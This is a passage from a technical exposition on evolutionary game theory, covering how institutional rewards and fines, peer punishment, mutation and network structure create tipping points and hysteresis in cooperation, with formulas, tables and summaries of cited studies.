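This changes if one defector in 10,000 tries cooperating in each time unit. There is then always a small group of cooperators when the fine reaches 1, and cooperation starts to grow from that group. The table gives the fine at which half of the population cooperates if the fine rises from 0.5 and 1 per cent of the population cooperates at the start.

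| Rise in δ per time unit | No newcomers | One defector in 10,000 tries cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| 0.001 | 1.51 | 1.07 |

With an inflow of cooperators, a slower rise in the incentive brings the jump closer to the true tipping point. The size of the inflow affects the jump only through its logarithm, so if one defector in a million tries cooperating, the jump under the slowest rise moves only from 1.07 to about 1.13. An authority that plans a slow rise could therefore gain a lot from paying a few people to cooperate from the start.

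The same delay is more dangerous when the fine falls. If the fine falls gradually from 0.7 in a population of cooperators with a few defectors, the defectors dwindle until it reaches the lower tipping point at 0.4. They then start to multiply, but without newcomers they regain their original share only when the fine reaches 0.1. An authority that stops at 0.3 because nothing seems to have gone wrong has already gone too far, since defectors are multiplying at a rate of 0.1 per time unit. Changing the incentive too fast in either direction also makes the measured hysteresis loop wider than the real one.

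### Rewards first, then fines

While cooperators are rare, rewarding them costs much less than everybody else would lose in fines, as the first table shows. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) built a policy on this difference in *First carrot, then stick*. They cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver's example of an arts fund that needs gifts from only 5 per cent of the population. The fund can print the donors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95 per cent would be silly.

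Their institution has the same budget of δ per head as in the model of shared fines, but spends a fraction w of it on rewards and the remaining 1 − w on fines. Each unit spent raises a cooperator's payoff by a or lowers a defector's by b. Defecting saves F = c(1 − r/n), as in the more common version of the game, and the relative payoff of cooperating is

g(x) = −F + δ[aw(1 + (1 − x) + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹) + b(1 − w)(1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)]

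The first sum shrinks as cooperation spreads and the second grows. Because g is linear in w, a mixture of rewards and fines is never better than the more effective of the two. The institution should spend everything on rewards while a times the first sum is larger than the second, and everything on fines after that. If rewards and fines are equally effective, the switch comes when half of the population cooperates. The switch point does not depend on the budget or on how productive the joint project is. If fines are 1.5 times as effective as rewards, the switch in groups of five comes at about 38 per cent cooperation.

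In the paper's example, n = 5, r = 2 and c = 1, so F = 0.6. Fines alone need a budget of 0.6 per head to start cooperation among defectors, and rewards alone need the same budget to complete it. With the switch, a budget of 0.31 is enough for both. Below that, rewards raise cooperation only to a stable mix. At δ = 0.2, for example, a population of defectors stops at about 26 per cent cooperators, while one that starts above the unstable mix of 74 per cent goes on to full cooperation. As the budget rises, the stable and unstable mixes move towards each other, meet at one half and vanish, and the population jumps to full cooperation.

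The policy lowers the upper tipping point from 0.6 to 0.31, but full cooperation still survives until the budget falls to 0.12, as it does under fines alone. Hysteresis therefore remains.

Chen and colleagues also compared the total cost of two tasks: establishing full cooperation from a single cooperator, and restoring it after a single defector appears. For the second task, rewards cost between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much as fines or the combined policy, because the institution has to pay every cooperator to win back one defector. This gap grows in proportion to population size. For the first task, fines cost as much as rewards or slightly more, and the combined policy costs much less than either. All three take a similar amount of time.

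The same ranking holds on a square grid of 10,000 players who interact only with their four neighbours. Under the combined policy, the institution looks at each neighbourhood separately and switches from rewards to fines wherever cooperators have become common enough. With r = 2 and a budget of 0.22 per head, rewards alone produced scattered islands of cooperators mixed with defectors. The combined policy produced similar islands at first, but local switches to fines then turned them into solid clusters that took over the grid.

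The result held under many variations, including smaller populations, larger neighbourhoods, other imitation rules, mistakes by players and by the institution, and an equal charge on everyone to fund the budget. A gradual shift, in which the fraction spent on rewards changed in proportion to the share of cooperators, did worse on the grid than the sudden switch. An institution that knew only the average share of cooperators in the whole population also did worse than one that knew the local share.

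People who hand out rewards and fines themselves seem to time the switch differently. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, participants also began with rewards and moved on to punishment, but they did so when contributions were falling, the point at which the incentive in the model switches back to rewards. It is still unclear whether the participants were making a mistake or responding to something the model leaves out.

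### The cheapest schedule

The combined policy changes the kind of incentive but keeps the budget per head fixed. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, let the budget vary and looked for the schedule that brings a population to a chosen share of cooperators at the lowest total cost. They assume the cost per unit of time is (nδ)²/2, so doubling the incentive quadruples the cost.

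They solved the problem with optimal control theory, but a shorter argument gives the same answer. The relative payoff of cooperating is δh(x) − F, where h(x) is the sum of powers for a shared fine or a shared reward. The time needed to raise x by a small step is proportional to 1/(δh − F), so the cost of that step is proportional to δ²/(δh − F). This is smallest when δh = 2F, so at every share x the cheapest incentive is twice the one that would just hold cooperation steady. A weaker incentive costs more because the step takes longer, and a stronger one costs more because the spending rate grows with δ².

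In an example with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the share of cooperators starts at one half and has to reach 99 per cent. As defectors disappear, the cheapest fine falls from 0.41 to 0.16 per head, while the cheapest reward rises from 0.41 to 0.79. Both move the population along the same path in the same time, but the rewards cost 68.57 and the fines 7.79. Neither schedule is the fastest, since a constant incentive of 0.5 costs more but raises cooperation more quickly at first.

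Fines are cheaper than rewards only if the initial share of cooperators is larger than the share of defectors that the authority will accept at the end, because the formulas for the two are mirror images. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (2023) derives the same condition for one updating rule on networks, in which a player dies and a neighbour's strategy takes the vacant place. If the population in the example above starts with 1 per cent cooperators, rewards alone and fines alone would each cost about 76. Using rewards until half the population cooperates and fines from then on would cost about 16.

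The rule of setting the incentive at twice the break-even level comes from assuming that cost grows with the square of the incentive. If cost grew in proportion to the incentive, each step toward cooperation would cost less the stronger the incentive, and the cheapest schedule would apply the strongest available incentive for the shortest time, as in the first table. The assumed relationship between cost and incentive strength therefore matters at least as much as the shape of the game.

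In the basic model, the break-even incentive is 1 − 0.6x, so the rule gives a schedule of 2 − 1.2x. The incentive starts at about 2, falls past the upper tipping point when 83 per cent cooperate, and ends at 0.8, still twice the lower tipping point. To follow this schedule, an authority must know the share of cooperators at every moment, or know the starting share and the speed of imitation well enough to calculate later shares in advance.

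### When defectors keep coming back

In these calculations, the scheme ends when the population reaches its target. Duong and Han (2021) point out in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* that if people occasionally switch strategy at random, defectors reappear and the institution has to keep paying. They study N people in a game without feedback, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b. The institution adds a constant δ to every cooperator's payoff or subtracts δ from every defector's, and spends δ on each person it rewards or punishes.

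Players copy better-paid players, and they do so more reliably the greater the strength of selection, s. To keep the population cooperative for at least a fraction ω of the time in the long run, the institution needs

δ ≥ c + b/(N − 1) + ln[ω/(1 − ω)]/[(N − 1)s]

With three players, b = 1.8, c = 1 and selection strength s = 1, a target of 70 per cent requires an incentive δ of at least 2.32. When selection is weak, the total cost rises steadily with δ, so the smallest incentive that meets the target is also the cheapest. When selection is strong, the cost rises, falls and rises again. At s = 10, an incentive of about 1.94 would meet the same target, but raising it to 2.16 reduces the expected cost from 26.4 to 25.6 because the population settles sooner after each random switch. The pattern changes at s = 5.75 for three players and at about s = 3.04 for fifty.

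When selection is weak, rewards cost less for targets below 50 per cent cooperation and fines cost less for targets above it, because the institution pays for each person it treats and so saves money by treating the smaller group. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) let the institution reward all cooperators or fine all defectors, whichever costs less at the time. Both options have the same effect on relative payoffs, so choosing between them can lower the cost without changing the level of cooperation. Chen and colleagues get the strongest incentive from a fixed budget, whereas this scheme provides a fixed incentive for the smallest budget. Both schemes switch between rewards and fines at 50 per cent cooperation when the two are equally effective. Unlike the constant incentive of 2021, the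 combined scheme requires a count of cooperators, which the model assumes the institution always has.

*Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) makes the same assumption and extends the analysis to games where the advantage of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate. These include the stag hunt and a collective-risk game, a common model of climate action in which group members lose their remaining money with some probability if too few of them contribute.

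In simulations with ten players, the total cost of incentives in a stag hunt rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, because incentives are hardly needed once most players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma the cost rose, fell and rose again, and in the snowdrift game the cost of rewards kept rising. The collective-risk game, in which two players in each group of five had to contribute, resembled the prisoner's dilemma when selection was strong, and the cost dipped further when the group was more likely to lose its money.

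To make cooperation the more common outcome in the long run, an incentive only has to make the advantage of cooperating positive on average over all possible numbers of cooperators. In the basic model with a large population, δ = 0.7 is enough, well below the 1 needed to start cooperation among defectors. At the lower value, the authority relies on random switches to carry the population over the threshold of one-half cooperators, and the long-run frequency of cooperation does not show how long that takes.

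### What people see and what the authority sees

These schedules are all based on the assumption that payoffs are public knowledge. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for the players in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*. Cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs by a fraction α, and defectors underestimate cooperators' payoffs by a fraction β. Negative values of α or β represent overestimates.

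If the two errors are equal, cooperation still spreads exactly when the incentive exceeds c. If α is larger than β, a prisoner's dilemma gains two stable outcomes even without feedback, because both strategies earn more as cooperation spreads and people discount this gain more heavily for defectors than for cooperators. The difference, (α − β)b times the share of cooperators, has the same effect as the feedback term κx. With b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and an incentive split evenly between rewards and fines, full defection and full cooperation are both stable for incentives between about 0.65 and 1.12. If β is larger, the two strategies coexist in a stable mix, and there is no hysteresis.

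The cheapest schedule is again twice the break-even incentive, and in this example it falls from 2.24 to 1.29 as cooperation spreads. The paper reports that errors can reduce its cost further. The largest saving occurs when the errors favour cooperation, with cooperators believing that defectors earn nothing and defectors seeing cooperators' payoffs doubled. Errors that favour neither side can raise the cost. If everyone sees only half of what others earn, the formula gives a cost one third higher than without errors, because people respond less to the incentive.

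The authority in this model makes no errors and knows the share of cooperators and the size of both biases. Mistakes by the authority could do more damage. In the basic model, cooperation collapses if the authority lowers its fine to 0.75 because it believes that half of the population cooperates when the true share is 40 per cent.

In other settings, the authority may find it easier to observe a shared resource than the behaviour of its users. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, compare two fines in a model where cooperators restore a resource and defectors deplete it. One fine is proportional to the resource's abundance, and the other to its scarcity.

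If the fine tied to abundance exceeds what a defector gains against a cooperator when the resource is plentiful, full cooperation with a plentiful resource becomes stable. Full defection with a depleted resource also stays stable and has by far the larger basin of attraction. In the paper's example, a population that started with 90 per cent cooperators and the resource at 70 per cent reached full cooperation, while one that started with 35 per cent cooperators and the resource at 30 per cent collapsed. The fine tied to scarcity can never make full cooperation stable, because it disappears when the resource recovers. Depending on its size and the payoffs, it leads to partial cooperation with a depleted resource, a stable middle state or endless cycles.

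The paper concludes that authorities should impose penalties early, while conditions are still good. This follows from the model for a population that already cooperates, but not for one that has collapsed, because a fine tied to abundance is close to zero when nothing is left. A fine tied to scarcity is then at its strongest and, if large enough, gives a few cooperators an advantage over the defectors around them, which the fine tied to abundance does not.

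## Peer punishment that evolves with cooperation

In the schemes described so far, an authority sets the size of the incentive. When people punish each other, the amount of punishment rises and falls with the number of people willing to punish, and punishing lowers their own payoffs. In the lobster fisheries of Maine, for example, groups of fishermen claim territories. Sethi and Somanathan (1996) recount in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* that intruders first get a warning and then lose their equipment, usually to a single fisherman who acts secretly and illegally. In their model of voluntary sanctions, overuse of a resource can always be a stable outcome. Restraint can also be stable if the sanctions are severe enough relative to the gains from overuse.

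Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami, in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, let the willingness to punish evolve together with cooperation. Each player inherits two probabilities, one of cooperating and one of punishing defectors.

### The critical synergy factor

Hintze and Adami use the ordinary public goods game. Each player plays with k others, and each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by r, the *synergy factor*, and shared among all k + 1 members. The game is a social dilemma when r is between 1 and k + 1, or between 1 and 5 with four co-players.

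Each member can then punish. A punisher takes β/k from every defector in the group and pays γ/k for each one. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large, well-mixed population and ρ the share of punishers. The average payoffs are

cooperator: r(kx + 1)/(k + 1) − 1

defector: rkx/(k + 1) − βρ

A player of either kind who punishes also pays γ(1 − x). Leaving that cost aside for now, the relative payoff of cooperating is r/(k + 1) − 1 + βρ, which is positive when

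r > (k + 1)(1 − βρ)

With k = 4 and β = 0.8, the critical value of r is 5 − 4ρ. If a quarter of the population punishes (ρ = 0.25), cooperation is advantageous when r is 4 or higher.

Hintze and Adami tested this formula by simulation, fixing everyone's probability of punishing at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The r at which the average probability of cooperating crossed one half matched 5 − 4ρ within the margin of error. In this test defectors punished as readily as cooperators, so ρ did not depend on x. In that case the formula gives a single critical value of r and predicts no hysteresis.

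### Why punishment protects whichever side is established

Hysteresis appears once punishment depends on cooperation. When the probabilities evolve, defectors who punish soon die out, because they pay for punishing and also suffer the fines. That leaves only cooperators who punish, with some probability π, so ρ = πx. Including their cost, the relative payoff of cooperating becomes

g(x) = r/(k + 1) − 1 − γπ + π(β + γ)x

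This is the straight-line model with r/(k + 1) as the incentive, c = 1 + γπ and feedback strength κ = π(β + γ). If everybody cooperates, a lone defector faces an expected fine of βπ, and cooperators pay almost nothing for punishing because there is hardly anyone to punish. Full cooperation is therefore stable as long as r exceeds (k + 1)(1 − βπ). If almost everybody defects, fines are too rare to matter, but a lone cooperator who punishes must pay to punish many defectors. Such cooperators therefore cannot spread until r exceeds (k + 1)(1 + γπ).

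The table gives both tipping points for k = 4, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2.

| Probability that a cooperator punishes | Cooperation collapses below r = | Punishing cooperators can invade above r = | Threshold share of cooperators at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 |

The 2017 review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* calls punishment a double-edged sword for this reason: it can stabilise cooperators below the critical point and defectors above it. The second effect occurs only if the newcomers are punishers. Once r exceeds 5, a cooperator who never punishes earns more than the surrounding defectors and can spread. In Hintze and Adami's model the two probabilities mutate separately, so such players appear, and full defection should not last far beyond r = 5.

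### Raising and lowering the synergy factor

The main simulations had 1,024 players, each with four randomly assigned co-players. In every update, 2 per cent of the players died and offspring of others replaced them. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. A generation therefore lasted about 50 updates. Each of an offspring's two probabilities had a 2 per cent chance of mutating to a random number between 0 and 1. The fine was β = 0.8 and the cost of punishing γ = 0.2, as in the table.

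At a constant r of 3, populations evolved towards full defection without punishment. At r = 4, players cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and punished about 20 per cent of the time. At r = 5, they almost always cooperated, and they punished about 40 per cent of the time.

Hintze and Adami then changed r slowly, in one sweep upwards and one downwards, and averaged 100 runs. Each sweep started with half of the population cooperating. With punishment, populations switched from cooperation to defection at about r = 4.15 as r fell, but kept defecting well past that value as r rose. Without punishment, the hysteresis loop was much weaker.

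In the formula, 5 − 4ρ equals the crossing value of 4.15 when 21 per cent of players punish. If cooperators had punished half of the time, cooperation would have survived down to r = 3. The payoffs suggest why it did not. A punisher earns γ(1 − x) less than a cooperator who does not punish, so punishers are at a disadvantage only when there are defectors. As r falls, defectors that arise by mutation survive longer, this disadvantage grows, and selection removes punishers when their fines are most needed.

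Without punishment, κ is zero and the theory predicts no loop. The weak loop that still appears probably arises because r changes too fast for the population to keep up, since cooperators and defectors earn almost the same near r = 5. The same delay may also account for part of the wider loop. Repeating the sweep at several speeds would separate the two causes.

### How unused punishment disappears

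When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers earn about the same as other cooperators because they have almost no one to punish. The probability of punishing then changes only by chance, a process called *neutral drift*. Mutations in this model draw new values uniformly between 0 and 1, so a drifting probability has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The simulated populations approached both values as cooperation became complete.

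Drift in how often cooperators punish can undo cooperation even when r does not change. At r = 4, a population whose cooperators punish half of the time returns to full cooperation whenever cooperators make up more than 60 per cent of it. If drift lowers the probability of punishing to 0.3, this tipping point rises to 87 per cent. Below 0.25, full cooperation is no longer stable, and a single defector can start a collapse.

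Hintze and Adami expect cooperation and defection to alternate near the critical point, because the return of defectors makes punishment useful again and punishers then drive them out. The payoffs explain why defectors return, but the return of punishers is harder to explain. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff while benefiting all cooperators equally, so individual selection works against it whenever there are defectors to punish. New punishers have to arise by mutation and accumulate by chance until there are enough to drive out the defectors.

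Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues found a similar cycle in a game that players may sit out (*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, 2011). In simulations with 100 players, punishers prevailed most of the time. Occasionally, cooperators who did not punish spread by drift. Defectors then exploited them, and most players stopped taking part until punishers returned. In the limit of strong imitation and very rare random changes, punishers make up about 94 per cent of a population of this size in the long run. If taking part is compulsory, only defectors remain, because contributors in this game get nothing back from their own contribution, however large r is.

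Sigmund and colleagues also examined a remedy in which players pay into a punishment fund before the game starts. Non-payers are visible even if everybody cooperates, and the fund can fine them as well as defectors. They therefore cannot spread by drift, and fund-payers take over almost completely. Average income is lower, however, because players have to finance the fund even when there are no offenders.

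A steady presence of defectors can also keep punishment in use. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) studies players who help cooperative partners and punish others. A population made up only of such players can drift towards unconditional cooperators, who let defectors in. But these players can form a stable mix with defectors if their share first exceeds a threshold. The 2017 review describes simulations on networks in which a small inflow of defectors through mutation sped up the spread of punishers.

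### Mutation, population size and chance

The theory predicts sudden jumps, but the simulated curves slope. Mutation is one reason. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, use a version of the replicator equation with a mutation rate μ:

dx/dt = (1 − μ)x(1 − x)g(x) + μ(1 − 2x)/2

The last term pulls the population towards an even mix. Without punishment and with k = 4, g is r/5 − 1 whatever the share of cooperators. If there is also no mutation, the population switches from all defectors to all cooperators at r = 5. With μ = 0.02, the equation gives 16 per cent cooperators at r = 4.75, 38 per cent at 4.95, 62 per cent at 5.05 and 84 per cent at 5.25.

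*Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (Hintze and Adami, 2010) used an earlier version of the punishment model to compare mutation rates of 0.1, 1 and 2 per cent. At higher rates, cooperation rose more gradually and passed one half at a higher r. At 2 per cent, a population of 1,024 produces about 20 mutants of each gene per generation, so neither defectors nor punishers are absent for long.

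Mutation can also remove one of two stable outcomes, as mistakes do under institutional fines. DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, analyse coordination games like the one between players who copy their partner's last move and players who always defect. In one example, the two outcomes merge into an even mix once the mutation rate is a little over 8 per cent. In another, one outcome disappears suddenly when the mutation rate reaches a tipping point, and the population moves to the other.

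Random choice has a similar blurring effect. Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, borrow methods from the physics of magnets for players in a row who form groups of three. They measure randomness by a *temperature* T, which is zero if players always take the better option. Without punishment, the share of cooperators is

1/(1 + e^(−(r/3 − 1)/T))

This passes one half at r = 3 for every temperature T and becomes steeper as T falls. *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) disputes the method used to derive the formula and reports that the critical point also depends on the cost of contributing.

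In a finite population, chance can also trigger the jump itself. In Hintze and Adami's model, a group of cooperators large enough to make punishment effective may form by chance and then grow quickly. This happens at different times in different runs, so an average over 100 runs changes gradually even if every run jumps.

Black and colleagues found that a population in a coordination game first settles around one outcome and then leaks to the other over a time that grows exponentially with the number of players N. Stronger selection lengthens the wait. The straight-line model gives a simple estimate if players copy one another with the probability that Sigmund and colleagues use, 1/(1 + e^(−s × payoff difference)), where s is the strength of selection. If mutation is rare, the time to leave full defection grows roughly in proportion to

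e^(Nsκx*²/2)

and the time to leave full cooperation follows the same formula with 1 − x* in place of x*. For κ = 0.6, s = 1 and 1,000 players, the factor is about 4,000 when the threshold x* is one sixth, and about 10³² when it is one half. With 100 players and a threshold of one half, it is only about 1,800.

Hysteresis loops therefore shrink when the incentive changes very slowly. As the incentive rises, the population jumps before the tipping point, once the waiting time has fallen to about the time that the authority spends near one level. As the incentive falls, the population likewise jumps back before the other tipping point. The next table gives rough loop widths for the model with c = 1, κ = 0.6 and s = 1, found by setting the factor above equal to the time spent near each level. In an infinite population, the width would be 0.6.

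| Players | Width with 1,000 time units near each level | Width with 1,000,000 time units near each level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | no loop |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Work on physical systems supports this picture. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, studied a particle pushed between two valleys by a slowly oscillating force. They proved that, without noise, the loop is larger than it would be under infinitely slow change, and the excess grows with the speed. Strong enough noise makes the loop smaller than the infinitely slow one, because it drives the particle over the barrier early. *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent* (2023) reports loops that grow with sweep speed and shrink with noise. *Dynamic hysteresis in an autocatalytic reaction network* (2026)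 finds that the loop in a chemical reaction network vanishes if the change is slow enough.

In a finite population, then, a quasi-static sweep must be slow enough for the population to settle near one outcome but too fast for chance to carry it to the other. The gap between these two time scales is enormous with thousands of people but may be very small in a village of a hundred.

### Other routes to cooperation

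Mutation changes where the stable outcomes lie. Helbing and Lozano (2010) call this *equilibrium displacement* in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They distinguish it from *equilibrium selection*, in which full defection and full cooperation stay where they are but gain or lose stability, and *equilibrium creation*, in which a new equilibrium appears.

Most known ways of supporting cooperation, including costly punishment, work by equilibrium selection. In Helbing and Lozano's analysis, punishment lowers a lone cooperator's relative payoff by γ and raises the feedback strength by β + γ. This agrees with the formula above for π = 1. A large enough fine therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

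Helbing and Lozano also describe how taxes that change over time can establish cooperation without a push over the threshold, by changing the game in stages. The first change makes cooperating worthwhile among defectors, which creates a snowdrift game with a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. The next makes cooperation the better choice whatever the share of cooperators. The last turns the game into a stag hunt, in which full cooperation remains stable. The rewards-then-fines policy of Chen and colleagues follows much the same path.

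Their example of equilibrium creation is group pressure that adapts to the amount of defection. The group rewards mutual cooperation, or punishes those who defect against a cooperator, with a strength proportional to the share of defectors. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c whatever the partner does, the relative payoff of cooperating becomes

g(x) = −c + 2Kx(1 − x)

where K measures the pressure. The second term is zero at both ends, because defectors who meet only defectors feel no pressure and a fully cooperative group exerts none. Full defection therefore stays stable and full cooperation unstable for every K, just as in the original game.

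Between x = 0 and x = 1, x(1 − x) is largest at one half. A new equilibrium appears there at K = 2c, and for larger K it splits into an unstable mix and a stable one. With c = 1 and K = 3, the unstable mix has 21 per cent cooperators and the stable one 79 per cent. If K then falls, the share of cooperators declines gradually from 79 to 50 per cent, then drops to zero at K = 2. This is a fold, as in the boat game. Raising K again does not restore cooperation by itself, but it makes a chance recovery easier. At K = 10, about 5 per cent cooperators are enough to start a recovery, and the stable mix has 95 per cent.

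Some defectors always remain, so the pressure is always used to some extent. It could not be lost through drift anyway, because Helbing and Lozano fix how the group responds instead of letting the response evolve. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets the intensity of punishment adjust over time to the share of cooperators. Depending on how it adjusts, the population can have two stable outcomes, settle at a mix of cooperators and defectors, or cycle indefinitely.

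## Cooperation on networks as temptation rises and falls

Most of the models so far let players meet at random, so cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. But people mostly deal with the same neighbours, colleagues or trading partners. A network represents this with a node for each player and a link between any two who play each other. If players copy only their neighbours, cooperators end up next to other cooperators and meet more cooperation than the average player. How much more depends on how the cooperators are arranged, and this dependence can produce hysteresis in a game that has none when players meet at random.

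The usual test case is the *weak prisoner's dilemma*, with a reward of 1, a temptation of b and a sucker's payoff of 0, the same as the punishment. With random partners, the relative payoff of cooperating is then

g(x) = (1 − b)x

This is negative at every share of cooperators if b is above 1, and positive if b is below 1. Only full defection is stable in the first case and only full cooperation in the second, so there is no bistability and no hysteresis loop. A fine for defecting against a cooperator lowers b by the amount of the fine, so a falling temptation corresponds to a rising incentive.

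### Copying better-off neighbours

In each round, everyone plays once with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Then everyone picks one neighbour at random. Players who earned at least as much as that neighbour keep their strategy. Players who earned less copy the neighbour with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by b times the larger of the two players' numbers of links. The divisor is the largest possible difference in payoffs, so the probability never exceeds 1.

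Suppose everyone has four links and everyone defects except three cooperators who are all linked to each other. Each cooperator earns 2. If no defector is linked to more than one of them, a defector next to a cooperator earns b, so none of the three ever switches as long as b is below 2.

The defectors next to the trio switch to cooperating because their cooperating neighbour earns more than they do. But a player who switches earns only 1, while the defectors further out now earn b from that player, so the player soon switches back. Under the copying rule, such a player cooperates about 57 per cent of the time if b is 1.2 and 18 per cent if b is 1.6.

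Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, found that after a long run on networks of 4,000 players with four links on average, some players always cooperated, some always defected and the rest kept switching. The permanent cooperators formed clusters surrounded by switchers. A cluster is stable if no member with m cooperating neighbours has a defecting neighbour with more than m/b cooperating neighbours. At b = 1.2, a member with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 and is safe next to a defector with two, who earns 2.4. At b = 1.6, the same defector earns 3.2, and the cluster starts to break up from its edge.

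### Raising and lowering the temptation

In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno varied b quasi-statically, without restarting the population. They began at a value of b where about half of the players cooperated and raised it until cooperation had almost disappeared. They then lowered b until almost everybody cooperated, and raised it again to complete the cycle.

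Each network had 120,000 players, because the model has no newcomers and a small population could easily get stuck at an extreme. The results depended on how unequal the numbers of links were:

| Network | Number of links per player | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | the same for everyone | fully reversible |
| Random (1,000 networks) | varies moderately, since every pair has the same chance of a link | hysteresis in every network, if b goes far enough |
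| Scale-free (5,000 networks) | varies enormously, with a few highly connected *hubs* | strong hysteresis in about 5 per cent of networks |

On random networks, cooperation lagged behind when b changed direction only if the population had come within about 0.2 per cent, or about 240 players, of full cooperation or full defection. If the sweep turned back earlier, cooperation followed the same path in both directions, even though its level changed a great deal on the way.

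This differs from the straight-line model, where the population stays at one extreme until it jumps to the other. On a random network, an authority that lets cooperation drop to 10 per cent can restore it by returning temptation to its old level. If it lets cooperation drop to 0.1 per cent, it has to reduce temptation below that level.

The 5 per cent figure for scale-free networks understates how common hysteresis is, because in most of these networks the sweep did not come close enough to the extremes. The proportion with hysteresis grew with network size, since a larger population can come closer to an extreme without reaching it. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then tried 100 scale-free networks with an added rule that stopped players from switching if fewer than a set minimum of their own type, at most 20 players, would remain. With this rule, every network showed strong hysteresis.

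Among the scale-free networks that showed hysteresis in the original sweeps, cooperation always followed about the same path as the temptation b rose, but its path as b fell varied widely between networks. Repeated cycles on the same network gave nearly the same curves, so the lag depends on the particular pattern of links. Cooperation returned to 99.9 per cent only after b fell below 1, where the game is no longer a social dilemma. With random partners, cooperation also spreads only once b is below 1, so in these cases the network helped preserve cooperation at high temptations but did not make full recovery easier.

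### How clusters break up and regrow

The lag on random networks comes from the clusters of permanent cooperators. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues counted the clusters and measured the largest one at each step, then averaged the results over 50 simulations.

| Temptation b | While b rises | While b falls |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.16 | one cluster contains nearly everyone | small clusters are still joining the largest one |
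| 1.23 | about 160 clusters, the largest with 15 per cent of players | about the same |
| 1.5 | fewer and smaller clusters | about the same |
| 1.6 | clusters continue to disappear | the largest cluster begins to grow and new ones form |
| 1.8 | one very small cluster | one very small cluster |

As b rises from a low level, the giant cluster holds together until about 1.16, because most of its members have only cooperators as neighbors, and then breaks up quickly. The small clusters disappear one after another as b rises further. The last one shrinks to almost nothing at around 2, where the trio in the example stops being safe.

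When b falls again, the one remaining cluster is too small to gain much from the switchers around it. It does not grow noticeably until b is about 1.6. Elsewhere, a new cluster can start only if several neighbouring players happen to cooperate at the same time, which becomes more likely as b falls. By 1.5, the level of cooperation is the same as it was at that value when b was rising. Below 1.23 the two paths differ again, because small clusters merge more slowly than the giant cluster broke up.

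Between 1.23 and 1.5, the two paths have nearly the same share of cooperators and the same number and size of clusters. What happens next therefore depends on which players belong to the clusters and how they are connected, as well as on the share of cooperators, whereas in the replicator equation it depends on the share alone.

Scale-free networks have a single cluster of cooperators, which contains the hubs. A cooperating hub earns a high payoff because it has many neighbours, and they copy it, which raises its payoff further. A defecting hub's payoff falls as its neighbours start to defect. Cooperation therefore survives at much higher temptations. When the temptation b falls again after a near-collapse, from about b = 3 downwards total cooperation is lower than it was on the way up, because the players around the cluster who switch between cooperating and defecting cooperate less often.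 The cluster itself is the same size as on the way up until b reaches about 2.5. It then falls behind too, because it grows by absorbing switchers.

### Is this really an effect of the network?

The weak prisoner's dilemma has no bistability when partners meet at random, so the hysteresis loops must come from the pattern of links. The result for regular networks supports this. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that hysteresis apparently occurs only when players have different numbers of links, although their paper does not show the curves for regular networks.

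The size of the loops is less certain, because the paper reports no sweeps at different speeds. New clusters form by chance, and are more likely to form the longer b stays at one level. A slower sweep would therefore probably give a narrower loop, just as chance crossings narrow the loop in a well-mixed population. The repeated cycles on the same network don't settle this, because a lag caused by changing b too quickly would also repeat.

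The model also assumes that people copy neighbours with higher payoffs and never change their partners. Networks that rewire can collapse in a different way. The paper also cites an experiment from the previous year in which the network did not affect how much people cooperated. The loops are therefore good evidence of what imitation on a fixed network can do, but only weak evidence about any particular group of people.

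### Games in groups of three

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the pattern of links creates the hysteresis loop. Networks of group games show abrupt jumps with a different origin. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2024), in *Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks*, placed players on a *hypergraph*, a network whose links can join more than two players, and used a mix of two-player and three-player games. Each player takes part in 20 games on average, with a temptation of 1.1 and a sucker's payoff of −0.1.

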